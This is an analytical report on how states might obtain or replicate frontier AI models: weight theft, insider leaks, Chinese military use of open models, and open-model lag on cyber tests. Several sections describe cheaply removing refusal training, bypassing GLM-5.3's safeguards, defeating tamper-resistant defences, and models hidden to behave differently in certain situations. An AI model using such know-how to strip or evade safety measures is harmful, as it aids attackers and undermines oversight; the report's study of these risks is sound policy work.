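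RAND wrote in 2024 that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security agencies. A model is hardest to protect while people are using it. A developer can lock away an unused model, but Mythos had to answer requests from about 200 organisations. Every additional copy, such as one on a military network, also gives a thief another place to steal the model from. Confidential computing is a promising remedy because it keeps the weights encrypted in memory, so that even the people who run the machine can't read them, but it was not ready for general use in 2024.

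Work on the highest level was still at an early stage two years later. In May 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, the first revision of a proposed standard for data centres.

The levels are rough estimates. The experts mostly agreed about the first two, but some thought SL3 would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. The estimates also predate models like Mythos, which can help a state break into a developer's network but can also help the developer find the vulnerabilities first. It's unclear which side gains more.

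The scale also assumes that the thief is a foreign state working in secret. Protecting a model is much harder if the developer's own government is willing to raid or hack companies at home. A Chinese developer would be in this position, though the Chinese government can probably get the model by asking for it.

### Where the developers stand

Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, a level on the company's own scale rather than the one above, is partly meant to protect its model weights from theft. On 14 May 2025, eight days before first applying the standard to a model, Anthropic narrowed it to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. It had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new exception is large because a foreign intelligence service could obviously try to steal the weights by recruiting an employee or taking over an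 employee's computer.

Anthropic's original policy promised stricter safeguards, including against theft, if a model passed a certain level of ability. The next standard, ASL-4, "would protect against model-weight theft by state-level adversaries", according to a passage quoted in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*. That article, which appeared before Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, says the promise is not really credible without more of a plan. It adds that no other developer even said it wanted to protect against states. Google DeepMind planned to reach only SL4, and only for far more capable models.

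Anthropic promises less in the July version of its rewritten *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which commits it to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections. It thinks security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" would probably be needed for a model that could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new biological weapon, or one that could automate AI research. But it recommends this level of security for the whole industry and says it cannot commit to following the recommendation alone. It has also started research projects on defending against the best-resourced attackers.

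Anthropic argues that if one developer paused to build better defences, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. This argument has some force for theft, since a state that wants a good hacking model can steal one from whichever developer guards its models worst. It is less convincing when one company has a model that nobody else can match, as Anthropic briefly did with Mythos Preview.

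*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares 12 policies from AI developers and lists protecting model weights as a common element. However, a policy can set a goal that the company hasn't reached.

Outside estimates put developers' security well below the level needed to stop a state. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, written after the reported Mythos breach of April 2026, puts the leading companies at about SL3. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk on FAR.AI's website, estimated that most were just finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4. This was a personal estimate, because the companies don't publish their levels. But it is consistent with Anthropic's admission that a sophisticated state would have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's biological abilities without safeguards. If the companies are at SL3, even a standard operation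 by a leading intelligence service could well succeed.

### Staff and know-how

Most of the experts in the 2024 study considered insiders a serious risk. They disagreed about how many employees should have access to the weights, and some wanted to cut the number to a few dozen at most. In October 2024, Anthropic said it planned to grant such access only temporarily and with another employee's approval. It also planned to put fake weights on its network that would trigger an alarm if anyone accessed them.

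These measures make it hard for one person to take the weights, but an employee can take know-how without copying the weights. The most valuable idea in a new model may be a training method that fits on a page. A page of 3,000 characters is about 24,000 bits, which a connection limited to 1 megabit a second can send in about a fortieth of a second, and the employee can also just remember it. Experts told Brass-Gershovich and colleagues that an important idea could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party.

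Stolen training methods can be more useful than a stolen model in the long run. A state can use the methods in every model it trains from then on, while a stolen model soon falls behind. From 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. However, methods are useful only to a state with the chips, data and researchers to train a large model, so China could make good use of them, but North Korea would probably get more from a model's weights.

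As their main defence, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose dividing up the research so that no employee knows all of it. At their highest level of security, the developer would also ban remote work on sensitive methods, restrict travel and provide living quarters on site. These measures would be hard on researchers, whose work often depends on combining ideas from several projects. Many would presumably leave for a company with fewer rules, taking with them knowledge that a court can't make them forget.

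### What thieves are known to have taken

The clearest confirmed theft of AI secrets involved know-how rather than a model's weights. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Over about a year, he had copied thousands of pages about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres to a personal account, while becoming involved with technology companies in China. In 2023, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology.

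Model weights have also leaked, though not secretly to a state. In 2023, after Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers, someone posted it online, and Meta could not get it back. Mistral, a French developer, confirmed a leak of one of its models in January 2024. RAND counts "at least one known case (and arguably two)" in which outsiders irreversibly obtained one of the most capable models of its time.

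The 2026 incident with Mythos Preview was less serious, because the reports describe unauthorised use of the model, not theft of a copy. Bloomberg reported in April that a small group of unauthorised users had gained access to the model. The next day, Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of access through a contractor's systems, according to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*. It had found no sign of a breach beyond those systems. *Closing the AI Security Gap* says the group got in on the day Anthropic launched its restricted programme. Nobody has suggested that these users worked for a government. But if they could get in through a contractor so quickly, a foreign intelligence service could probably do the same, at least until Anthropic noticed and closed the account.

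The lack of a confirmed theft by a state is only weak evidence that none has happened. According to RAND, most state-backed and similarly persistent hacking groups go undiscovered for years, and many national security experts said that the vast majority of the most advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The thief would want to keep the theft secret, and a developer that discovered it might too. Suppose someone thought there was a 30% chance that a state had already stolen a leading model, and a 20% chance that such a theft would have become public. Hearing of no theft should lower the 30% estimate only to about 26%.

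Chinese companies allegedly used fake accounts to copy Claude's answers. They would have had no reason to do this if they had Claude's weights, so they probably didn't have them. This is only limited evidence about theft by states, because an intelligence service that had stolen a model for hacking would have good reason not to share it with a commercial developer, whose products might reveal the theft.

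## Can a state adapt openly released models and undo their filtering?

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so a state can download the model, train it further on military text and run it on a network the developer can't see. Researchers linked to China's army have experimented with American and Chinese models in this way. If the developer trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, a state can undo that training cheaply. Keeping dangerous material out of the training data works much better, but mainly against people who don't already have the material.

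### How an army adapts a model

An army starts by choosing a model that fits on its computers and works well in its language. *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) reports that Chinese researchers faulted Llama, the open model family of the American company Meta, for being trained on general text with little on military subjects and too little Chinese. They collected military dialogues and documents and fine-tuned the model on them to make up for this.

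A popular method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), makes this cheap by leaving the original weights alone. Much of a language model's work consists of multiplying lists of numbers by large matrices. LoRA replaces a matrix *W* with

*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

where *B* is tall and narrow and *A* is short and wide. Only *B* and *A* change during training. In the Llama model with 13 billion parameters, a typical matrix has 5,120 rows and 5,120 columns, or about 26 million numbers. If *B* has 8 columns and *A* has 8 rows, they contain 81,920 numbers between them, about 0.3% as many. A university laboratory can afford this, and so can almost any army.

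The engineers then connect the model to documents and tools. A search program can find passages in the army's files related to a question and add them to the request, so the model can use a report written that morning. Other software can act on the model's answers. Researchers at AVIC, China's state-owned aircraft manufacturer, had Llama 2 choose the general settings for jamming an enemy radar in simulated air combat, while a second program made the rapid adjustments. Cheung reports that this improved the jamming score by about 25 to 31%. The researchers designed both the simulation and the score, so the result is only weak evidence about real combat.

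The last step is to test the adapted model against others on military tasks. The best-known Chinese example shows that this is harder than it sounds.

### ChatBIT

*Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024) describes ChatBIT, a Llama-based model designed to gather and process intelligence and answer military questions. Its six developers came from three institutions, two of them part of the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's leading research body. They fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter model on 100,000 records of military dialogue.

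The developers probably used the first LLaMA, which leaked in 2023. Pomfret and Pang say the original model was Llama 2 and date its release to February 2023, but Llama 2 came out that July. Cheung cites the February paper on the first LLaMA and gives a training set of one trillion tokens, which fits that model. Llama 2 was trained on twice as many.

ChatBIT did better than Vicuna-13B, another adaptation of Llama, on BLEU and ROUGE, two standard measures that count the words and phrases an answer shares with a reference answer. A model trained on military dialogues will tend to use the expected vocabulary, so it can score well without understanding the subject any better. In one of the developers' examples, ChatBIT correctly described the work of the US Army Research Laboratory, while Vicuna did not.

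Pomfret and Pang also wrote that ChatBIT beat models "roughly 90% as capable" as GPT-4. According to Cheung, that figure came from claims about Vicuna. Vicuna's developers had used GPT-4 as a judge and claimed that Vicuna reached about 90% of the quality of ChatGPT, which then ran on an older model than GPT-4. ChatBIT had beaten Vicuna, a small academic chatbot, which is much less impressive than coming close to GPT-4.

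Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, called the 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" beside the trillions of tokens used to train most models. The comparison is true but a little unfair, because ChatBIT's developers were fine-tuning a model that had already learned language. Fine-tuning on 100,000 examples can change a model's style and vocabulary considerably, but it is less likely to give a small model the judgement of an intelligence analyst.

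The developers hoped to extend ChatBIT to strategic planning, simulated training and command decisions. Reuters could not establish whether anyone had put it into service. The published examples did not require any dangerous capability that Meta had filtered out. The developers wanted an ordinary assistant for military work, and the obstacle they faced was legal.

### Why licences did not stop them

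Meta's terms ban use of its models for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". Molly Montgomery, Meta's director of public policy, said any use by the Chinese army was "unauthorized". Fortune (2024) reported that Meta called the outdated version of Llama "irrelevant".

To enforce a licence, a developer must discover the breach and take the user to a court that will uphold the terms. ChatBIT became known because the researchers who built it published a paper about it. An army that kept quiet and ran the model offline would probably escape notice. Even if Meta discovered a breach, it would need a court willing to rule against the Chinese army, and a favourable ruling would not delete the army's copies of the model.

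Meta's ban on military use of Llama probably restricted American defence contractors more than the Chinese army, since Meta could sue the contractors at home. A few days after the ChatBIT story, Meta announced that it would let them use Llama for military work.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek also banned military use in its December 2024 licence for the first version of its V3 model. A month later, it released its next major model, R1, under the MIT licence, which contains no such ban, so Chinese officers can use R1 without breaching its licence.

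Some of them may still be using an American model. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick cite a Chinese army laboratory that wanted to run "DeepSeek-70B". DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion parameters. The 70-billion version that DeepSeek released with it is Meta's Llama 3.3, fine-tuned on R1's answers, so the laboratory most likely meant that one. If so, Meta's terms still apply, but they are no easier to enforce.

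Some newer Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, according to a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China. These terms may help a developer collect money from a large company, but they don't let anyone inspect a military network.

### What Chinese procurement records show

By 2025 the Chinese army's interest had shifted towards Chinese models. DeepSeek's models were much stronger than the early Llama models and could run on Huawei's chips, which reduced dependence on the United States. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) found dozens of procurement documents from the previous six months in which the army requested tools based on DeepSeek. The platform that publishes these documents posts about 25,000 notices a day, so they were a tiny share of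 the army's purchases.

Reuters also reviewed army tenders and found a dozen that named DeepSeek and one that named Alibaba's Qwen. It could not verify all the tenders that Cheung and Lau had seen, as the Taipei Times (2025) reported. McFaul and Bresnick, who work at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), later found similar requests in a much larger collection. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes others from the House report. Together they cover a wide range of work:

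| Date | Models named | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | GLM | An office network where the army could adapt the model |
| March 2025 | DeepSeek and others | A cyber training range with "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration" |
| May 2025 | DeepSeek, Qwen | Research on electromagnetic and infrared modelling |
| August 2025 | DeepSeek | Translation, flight path analysis and comparison of images |
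| January 2026 | DeepSeek, Qwen | Servers for a command information system |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi, MiniMax | Software development and AI agents on a network without internet access |

The advantage of open weights is clearest in the last request, because the army can keep its questions on its own network, where the developer cannot monitor the work or change the model later.

Most of the listed tasks are mundane, such as translation and programming, and an army can use an open model for them without removing any safeguards. Using a model on the cyber range comes closer to what developers filter, since they often train models to refuse to attack networks. But the range is for training, and the House committees did not identify a live operation in which the army had used DeepSeek.

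A tender shows what a unit wants to buy, but not whether a supplier delivered the system, whether it worked or whether soldiers use it. McFaul and Bresnick state that their documents do not support comprehensive claims about how widely the army has adopted AI. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) studied thousands of earlier requests from 2023 and 2024, which likewise show what the army wanted to buy. According to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*, the short deadlines in such requests suggest cheap experiments more than finished weapons.

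Patents are even weaker evidence, because an inventor can patent an idea without building anything. Reuters reviewed hundreds of papers, patents and procurement records, as reported in TechCentral's *How Beijing's army of robot dogs and AI drones could redefine warfare* (2025). The article also describes an actual vehicle, the P60, which the state-owned arms manufacturer Norinco presented in February 2025. It can carry out combat-support tasks by itself at 50 kilometres an hour and was "powered by DeepSeek". A large language model would be an odd choice for steering at that speed, so DeepSeek may do something else, such as interpret orders.

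The evidence of use in offices and laboratories is better. Cheung and Lau report that a senior designer at AVIC said his team was using DeepSeek for aircraft research. They also found that private companies had won most of the army's contracts for DeepSeek tools, so at least some requests led to contracts. Recorded Future (2025), a security company, judged that the army had "likely procured" generative AI for intelligence work. FDD (2026), a Washington policy institute, goes further and calls DeepSeek "an integral part" of the army's efforts to streamline its health system. A July tender in the House report called for DeepSeek or Qwen to help write medical records, which makes FDD's claim plausible but doesn't show that the system is in general use.

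Some Chinese military writers have doubts about the models. Cheung and Lau cite reports of unsteady response times, tests with too few samples and a tendency to assign targets too aggressively. One complaint is that R1 is too large for small drones and that the "more compact" V3 suits them better but reasons less deeply. But DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further, so both have 671 billion parameters. At 8 bits each, the weights alone need 671 gigabytes of memory, far more than a small drone could carry. The writers may have had smaller versions in mind, but the confusion suggests some of this literature is based on little experience with the models.

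The Chinese army has very probably used open models for office work, research and trials. Public evidence that it has put them into weapons or used them in cyber operations is still limited, but that proves little, because its most sensitive purchases would presumably not appear on an open procurement site.

### Removing refusals

An army can modify an open model that refuses its requests. Refusal training leaves the underlying knowledge in place, so someone with the weights only has to remove the model's refusals, which is far easier than teaching it biology or programming. In *BadLlama* (2023), Gade, Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for less than $200 while keeping its general abilities.

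Larger models cost more to alter, but not enough to matter to a state. The House Homeland Security Committee puts the cost of altering GLM-5.3, a 320-billion-parameter model that the Chinese developer Zhipu released in August 2026, at "a few thousand dollars in compute". Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that Anthropic's researchers altered a copy of the model to weaken its refusals, and that the copy could still do most of its normal tasks.

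GLM-5.3 is more relevant here than ChatBIT because it has capabilities that American developers have withheld. Kumari reports that it built complete working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on a test based on flaws in the Chrome browser. Mythos Preview succeeded in 56, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In another test, a smaller version of GLM-5.3 combined two known flaws into an exploit in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention, at a cost of $20.40.

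Anthropic ran these tests itself, and it competes with Zhipu. However, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) points out that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation also called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open model. Building an exploit is only one part of breaking into a network, so the similar scores don't show that GLM-5.3 matches Mythos Preview in a whole attack.

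Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, even without altering the model. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. A state running its own copy of GLM-5.3 can also retry as often as it likes. If each attempt had an independent 64% chance of success, at least one of three attempts would succeed about 95% of the time.

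The House committees also reported "moderate confidence" that Zhipu has a channel to a cyber unit of the Chinese army, because people associated with the unit had visited Zhipu's headquarters several times. The report does not describe what they discussed. The army could ask Zhipu for a version of its model without refusals, but it could remove them itself so easily that it would hardly need to ask.

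### Safeguards that resist retraining

Some researchers have tried to make refusals harder to remove. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa et al., 2024) describes a method that simulates attacks during training. A program fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful material, and the developer then adjusts the original weights so that this kind of fine-tuning has less effect. After many rounds, an attacker should find it hard to restore the dangerous ability. In the paper's tests, the safeguards withstood hundreds of steps of fine-tuning.

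But a real attacker can use a different method from the imitated attack. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi et al., 2024) found that even small changes to the attack could defeat such defences. A developer cannot repair a defence after releasing the weights, while a state can keep testing new attacks for years.

*TamperBench* (Hossain et al., 2026) introduced a common test of how well models resist tampering, which had been lacking. It applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open models, some with extra defences, and tuned the attack settings for each model. This tuning is useful because a defence can look strong against a badly tuned attack. Some defences held up better than others, but the benchmark can't include attacks that nobody has published.

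### Leaving the knowledge out

It is harder to give a model knowledge it never had. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) tested this by training language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without text related to biological threats. To filter the text, a list of terms first flagged documents that might be dangerous, and a classifier then examined those more closely. The filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

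The filtered models did badly on questions about biological threats but about as well as the ordinary model on other subjects. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models for as many as 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. Their resistance was substantial, more than ten times that of existing defences added after training.

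Three hundred million tokens is roughly 225 million words, or 2,500 books of 90,000 words each. Collecting that much relevant text is real work for an amateur. Computing power is a much smaller obstacle. A common estimate for training is six operations per parameter for each token, so in this case

6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10⁸) ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations

One modern AI chip can adapt an openly released model and undo its filtering in less than a day. A larger model would need more computation, but the cost would still be small for a state.

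Filtering also has a weakness that fine-tuning tests don't reveal. The filtered model could still use the missing information if a user put it in the request or let the model find it with a search tool, because filtering had removed facts from the model's memory but not its ability to read and reason. O'Brien and colleagues therefore recommend combining filtering with other defences.

It's also unclear how well the results apply to the largest models, which may be able to work out missing facts from related subjects. The tests mostly measured knowledge, which is only part of what someone needs to make a weapon.

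Some specialised biology models also have gaps in their training data. Evo 2, an open model from the Arc Institute in California, was trained on DNA. Its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells, because they feared misuse. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (2025), Black and colleagues fine-tuned Evo 2 on viruses that infect humans, which made it better at predicting the sequences of related viruses it had not seen. It did only a little better than chance on one harder task, and was still far from being able to design a virus. But the fine-tuning had begun to fill the gap, using sequences available to any competent laboratory.

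### Does filtering stop a state?

Filtering training data should be most effective against someone who has neither experts nor documents. Such a person may not know which papers matter, which results are wrong or what to ask. A model that lacks knowledge of the subject can't fill these gaps, and someone who tries to retrain it first has to find the right material.

A government with a weapons programme like the Soviet biological one, which employed tens of thousands of people, has specialists and secret records of experiments that were never on the internet. It could fine-tune a filtered model on those records or include the relevant pages with each question. The filtered model would lack textbook knowledge that the state already has, but it could still do the reasoning that the state may want.

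Filtering can still hinder some states. A small country without a weapons programme may at first be little better equipped than a private group. Even a well-equipped state might get worse advice from a model newly given material on a subject than from one thoroughly trained on it. Probably nobody outside government has tested this with classified data, so the size of the effect is unknown.

OpenAI came closer to simulating a determined adversary when it tested its open model gpt-oss before releasing it in August 2025. It had filtered some hazardous biological material from the model's training data. Its researchers then trained versions of the model to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity, and gave the biology version access to the web. The altered models still did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had judged below its "High" risk level. But a state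 could spend more time on the work, use secret data and start from a stronger open model.

Filtering training data is much less promising for cybersecurity, where the best open models now seem most useful to a military. A developer can remove many papers about dangerous pathogens and still have a good general assistant, but the skills for cyberattacks overlap too much with ordinary programming to be removed in the same way. Open developers therefore have to restrict cyber skills mainly through refusals, which a state can remove, or withhold the weights.

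### Open release or holding back

Supporters of open release point to the people it benefits. Defenders can run an open model on private code that they would never send to another company, and Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that GLM-5.3's abilities can help defenders too. Governments without a leading AI company can build on open models. Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* lists two government-funded Japanese models built on DeepSeek and Qwen, and says Singapore's flagship model also uses Qwen. Building on open models leaves these countries less exposed to a sudden decision in Washington like the one that cut foreigners off from Anthropic's models in June.

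In 2024, Meta's president of global affairs, Nick Clegg, also argued that open models would become a worldwide standard, and that it would be Chinese if the United States did not provide one. Meta had a business interest in saying so, but the prediction looks fairly good. Luong (2026) found in *Two Loops* that the Chinese model family Qwen had become the largest on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, with over 100,000 derivatives, so by then China did not need Meta to keep releasing Llama.

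This also limits what a single developer can achieve by withholding a model. William Hannas, an analyst at CSET, saw no way to keep China out of "the cookie jar". Withholding a model changes little if a state can use an equally good open one instead. It matters most when the model can do something that no open model can.

The main argument against releasing such a model is that the developer can't take it back. Zhipu held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The delay may have let some defenders prepare, but after the release Zhipu could no longer choose who used it or stop an attacker. That August, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, publicly warned about open models with cyber skills near the state of the art. OpenAI sells closed models, so he was also warning about its competitors.

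The House Homeland Security Committee describes breaches at several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October 2026. According to public reports it cites, the attacker used an open-source penetration-testing tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The case shows that attackers can use an open model in serious attacks, but not that a state was responsible or that the attack would have failed without AI.

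A state that relies on another country's open model also takes a risk, because the developer may have trained it to behave differently in certain situations. The House committees warn that ordinary tests may not detect this. Some Chinese military analysts similarly worry that someone could tamper with the open parts of DeepSeek's software. Fine-tuning may not remove a behaviour that the new owner doesn't know about. A military can reduce the danger by keeping the model off the internet and away from weapons, but this makes the model less useful.

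The case for withholding a model's weights is strongest for cyber models that are clearly ahead of every open one. Releasing the weights helps defenders, but a developer can give many defenders access without publishing them, as Anthropic did with Mythos. Publishing them also gives the model to every other government, including those that could neither build a comparable model nor steal one. Ordinary models have wide benefits when released openly, and militaries mostly gain better office software from them, so I doubt a ban on release would deny a large state much that it could not get elsewhere.

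## How long does withholding delay a state that builds its own?

Withholding a model delays other states, but they can still train a comparable one themselves. Governments don't publish results from secret programmes, so the best evidence is how long Chinese companies take to catch up with American ones. For cyber abilities like those of Mythos Preview, the delay now looks like six months to a year. Defenders can repair a lot of software in that time, but a delay of that length helps much less against a biological weapon.

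### The lag in public tests

Epoch AI combines many tests into one score for each model. By this score, the best open-weight models were an average of four months behind the best closed ones from January to late May 2026. To calculate the lag, Epoch took the best open model available on each day and found the latest date on which the leading model had not been clearly better. The average difference in score was eight points, about as much as OpenAI gained between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

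This method favors the open models. Epoch resampled its data many times and counted an open model as matching an older closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. If Epoch had required the open model to score higher outright, the lag would have been six months.

Open models only approximate what China can build, but in early 2026 the approximation seems to have been close. Moonshot's open Kimi K2.6 scores 151.6 in Epoch's table, while Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, which customers could use only through an API, scores 149.1. So there was no sign that Chinese companies were selling access to models much better than their open ones.

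The real lag is probably longer than four months, because developers can tune their models to published test questions. *How far behind are open models?* compares public tests with private ones and estimates that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. That would make the lag nearly eight months, although some of the difference between the two kinds of test may come from outside companies that host the open models badly.

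The best comparison for hacking skills is AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), which puts open-weight models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI gave the models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks and ran them ten times on The Last Ones, its 32-step simulated attack. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 did about as well on the short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, but on the simulated attack it only matched Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks.

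That range makes DeepSeek look slightly more capable than it is. On The Last Ones, V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had come out seven months earlier and was not a leading cyber model even then. But at list prices, a full-length run of V4-Pro cost about $1.19, compared with $46 for GLM-5.2 and $85 for either Opus model, so a state could afford many more attempts with it.

AISI did not try to maximize the open models' performance, so it may have slightly underestimated them. It also warned that its results do not predict how soon open models will match the jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Its American counterpart, CAISI, likewise judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model for cyber work at its release but significantly weaker than the best closed American models.

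### Kimi K3

A week after Moonshot presented Kimi K3 in July, two government institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, published their own test results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

One of their tests, ExploitBench, uses 41 flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript and gives a model credit for each step towards a complete exploit. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber*. K3 never reached the most serious step, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. The best American models reached it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

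On The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had averaged step 16 in AISI's earlier tests, so K3 was about five months behind on this measure. But K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, three months after AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to do so. A state that can try many times may not need a reliable model, as long as its failed attempts don't alert the target.

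The institutes switched off the American models' safeguards for these tests but did not need to for K3, whose safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* similarly found that K3 could keep a long attack going much better than GLM-5.2 but had no verified successes on the hardest set of challenges. Outside cybersecurity, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues consider K3 and GLM-5.3 capable of many of the programming tasks that Anthropic's customers pay for (*Are Open Models Catching Up?*, 2026).

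Outsiders have therefore confirmed that K3 is a strong model, but not that it equals the best American ones. Their tests also can't show whether its gains came from a new architecture, as Moonshot claims, or from distillation. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain K3's weakness at exploits. That would make sense if filters kept exploit code out of the copied answers.

### Did public models reproduce Mythos's findings?

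Soon after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, two security companies claimed that models already on sale could find many of the same flaws. If they were right, withholding Mythos did not delay anyone from finding those flaws. Both companies sell AI security tools and would benefit if customers believed Mythos was unnecessary.

Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on five of Anthropic's published examples, with three attempts at each. Both models found the flaws in the FreeBSD operating system and the Botan encryption library every time. Only Opus 4.6 found the one in OpenBSD, another operating system. Neither model got further than a partial result on the video software FFmpeg or the encryption library wolfSSL.

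To find the FreeBSD flaw, the models had to spot that the program copies data from the network, without checking its length, into a space with 96 bytes left. The data can be as long as 400 bytes, so an attacker can overwrite up to 304 bytes of memory beyond the space.

Vidoc Security told the models which file to examine. Each model then divided the file into parts and examined them one at a time, so nobody pointed it to the faulty lines. But the FreeBSD kernel, the core of the operating system, has about 35,000 files, and finding the right one is a large part of the work. In the Botan case, the published prompt also named a second file that the model could check.

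In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort, who founded the security company AISLE, gave models even more help. He showed eight small or cheap models the faulty FreeBSD function and told them that some of the data came from the network. All eight found the flaw. After a reader's criticism, he also gave six models the repaired function. Only one was right about both versions in every run. Three reported a flaw in the repaired version every time, and a model that can't tell faulty code from repaired code is not much use to an attacker.

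Fort said clearly that this test did not show that open models could find and exploit the flaw by themselves. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* objects that people often cited the test as if it did.

*System Over Model* describes Fort's second, fairer test. He used a simple program to have a very cheap OpenAI model check every file in the FreeBSD kernel separately, about 7.5 million lines in total, without telling it where to look. Hundreds of findings remained after the model filtered them, so he and his coding assistants reviewed the 30 to 40 most promising. Several were real bugs that nobody had reported, and FreeBSD's maintainers have confirmed some of them. The model use for the whole project cost less than $100.

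However, Fort tested his program on Mythos's best-known FreeBSD flaw by giving it only the file that contained the flaw. He argues that a full scan would give the same result because the program looks at each file separately. This is reasonable, but if the program wrongly flagged just 1% of 35,000 files, somebody would still have to pick out the real flaw from 350 false alarms. clearbluejar, in *System Over Model, Tested*, had this problem with only about 50 files. One of two open models found the flaw on a second run, but false alarms buried it.

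Neither company's tests produced a working exploit for the FreeBSD flaw, and Mythos Preview's lead was clearest in building exploits. Epoch AI estimates that the model was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend on tests that mostly measure exploit-building, with a range of three to 13 months. Epoch is less sure that the model was much better at finding flaws. Mythos found only one minor flaw in curl, a widely used data-transfer program that AI tools had already checked many times, and raised four false alarms.

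The withheld capability was therefore mainly building exploits and sorting real flaws from false ones. An intelligence service already employs people who can do both, so it can use public models to look for flaws and have its staff do the rest. Withholding Mythos delays such a service less than it delays a group without experts.

For exploit-building, six months to a year is a reasonable estimate of the delay. If Chinese developers stay five months behind the old trend and Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of it, they will need about a year to match Mythos Preview. Only four months after Mythos Preview appeared, GLM-5.3 built almost as many Chrome exploits in one test. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed models across a wider set of cyber tests.

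### How much cheaper is it to follow?

A state that trains its model later needs less computing power, because researchers keep finding better methods. If efficiency improves by a factor of *r* each year, a training run that needed *C*₀ operations will after *t* years need only

*C* = *C*₀ / *r*ᵗ

Epoch AI estimates, speculatively, that xAI used 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, which it released in July 2025. If efficiency improves three to six times a year, the same result would later require:

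| Time after the original run | Operations at 3 times a year | Operations at 6 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.9 × 10²⁶ | 2.0 × 10²⁶ |
| 1 year | 1.7 × 10²⁶ | 0.8 × 10²⁶ |
| 2 years | 0.6 × 10²⁶ | 0.1 × 10²⁶ |

An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and perhaps 40% of that in a real training run. At that rate, the original run would need about 145,000 chips for 100 days. A year later, 24,000 to 48,000 would be enough. At $2 per chip per hour, the cost would fall from about $700 million to between $115 million and $230 million, not counting staff and failed experiments.

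The rate of improvement is very uncertain. The estimate that better methods halved the computing needed every eight months from 2012 to 2023 equals a 2.8-fold reduction each year. The margin of error for the halving time runs from about five to 14 months, which equals a yearly reduction of between 5.3-fold and 1.8-fold. At the slowest rate, the follower would still need 2.8 × 10²⁶ operations after a year. These figures are also based on how well models predict text, and the computing needed for skills like hacking may not fall at the same rate.

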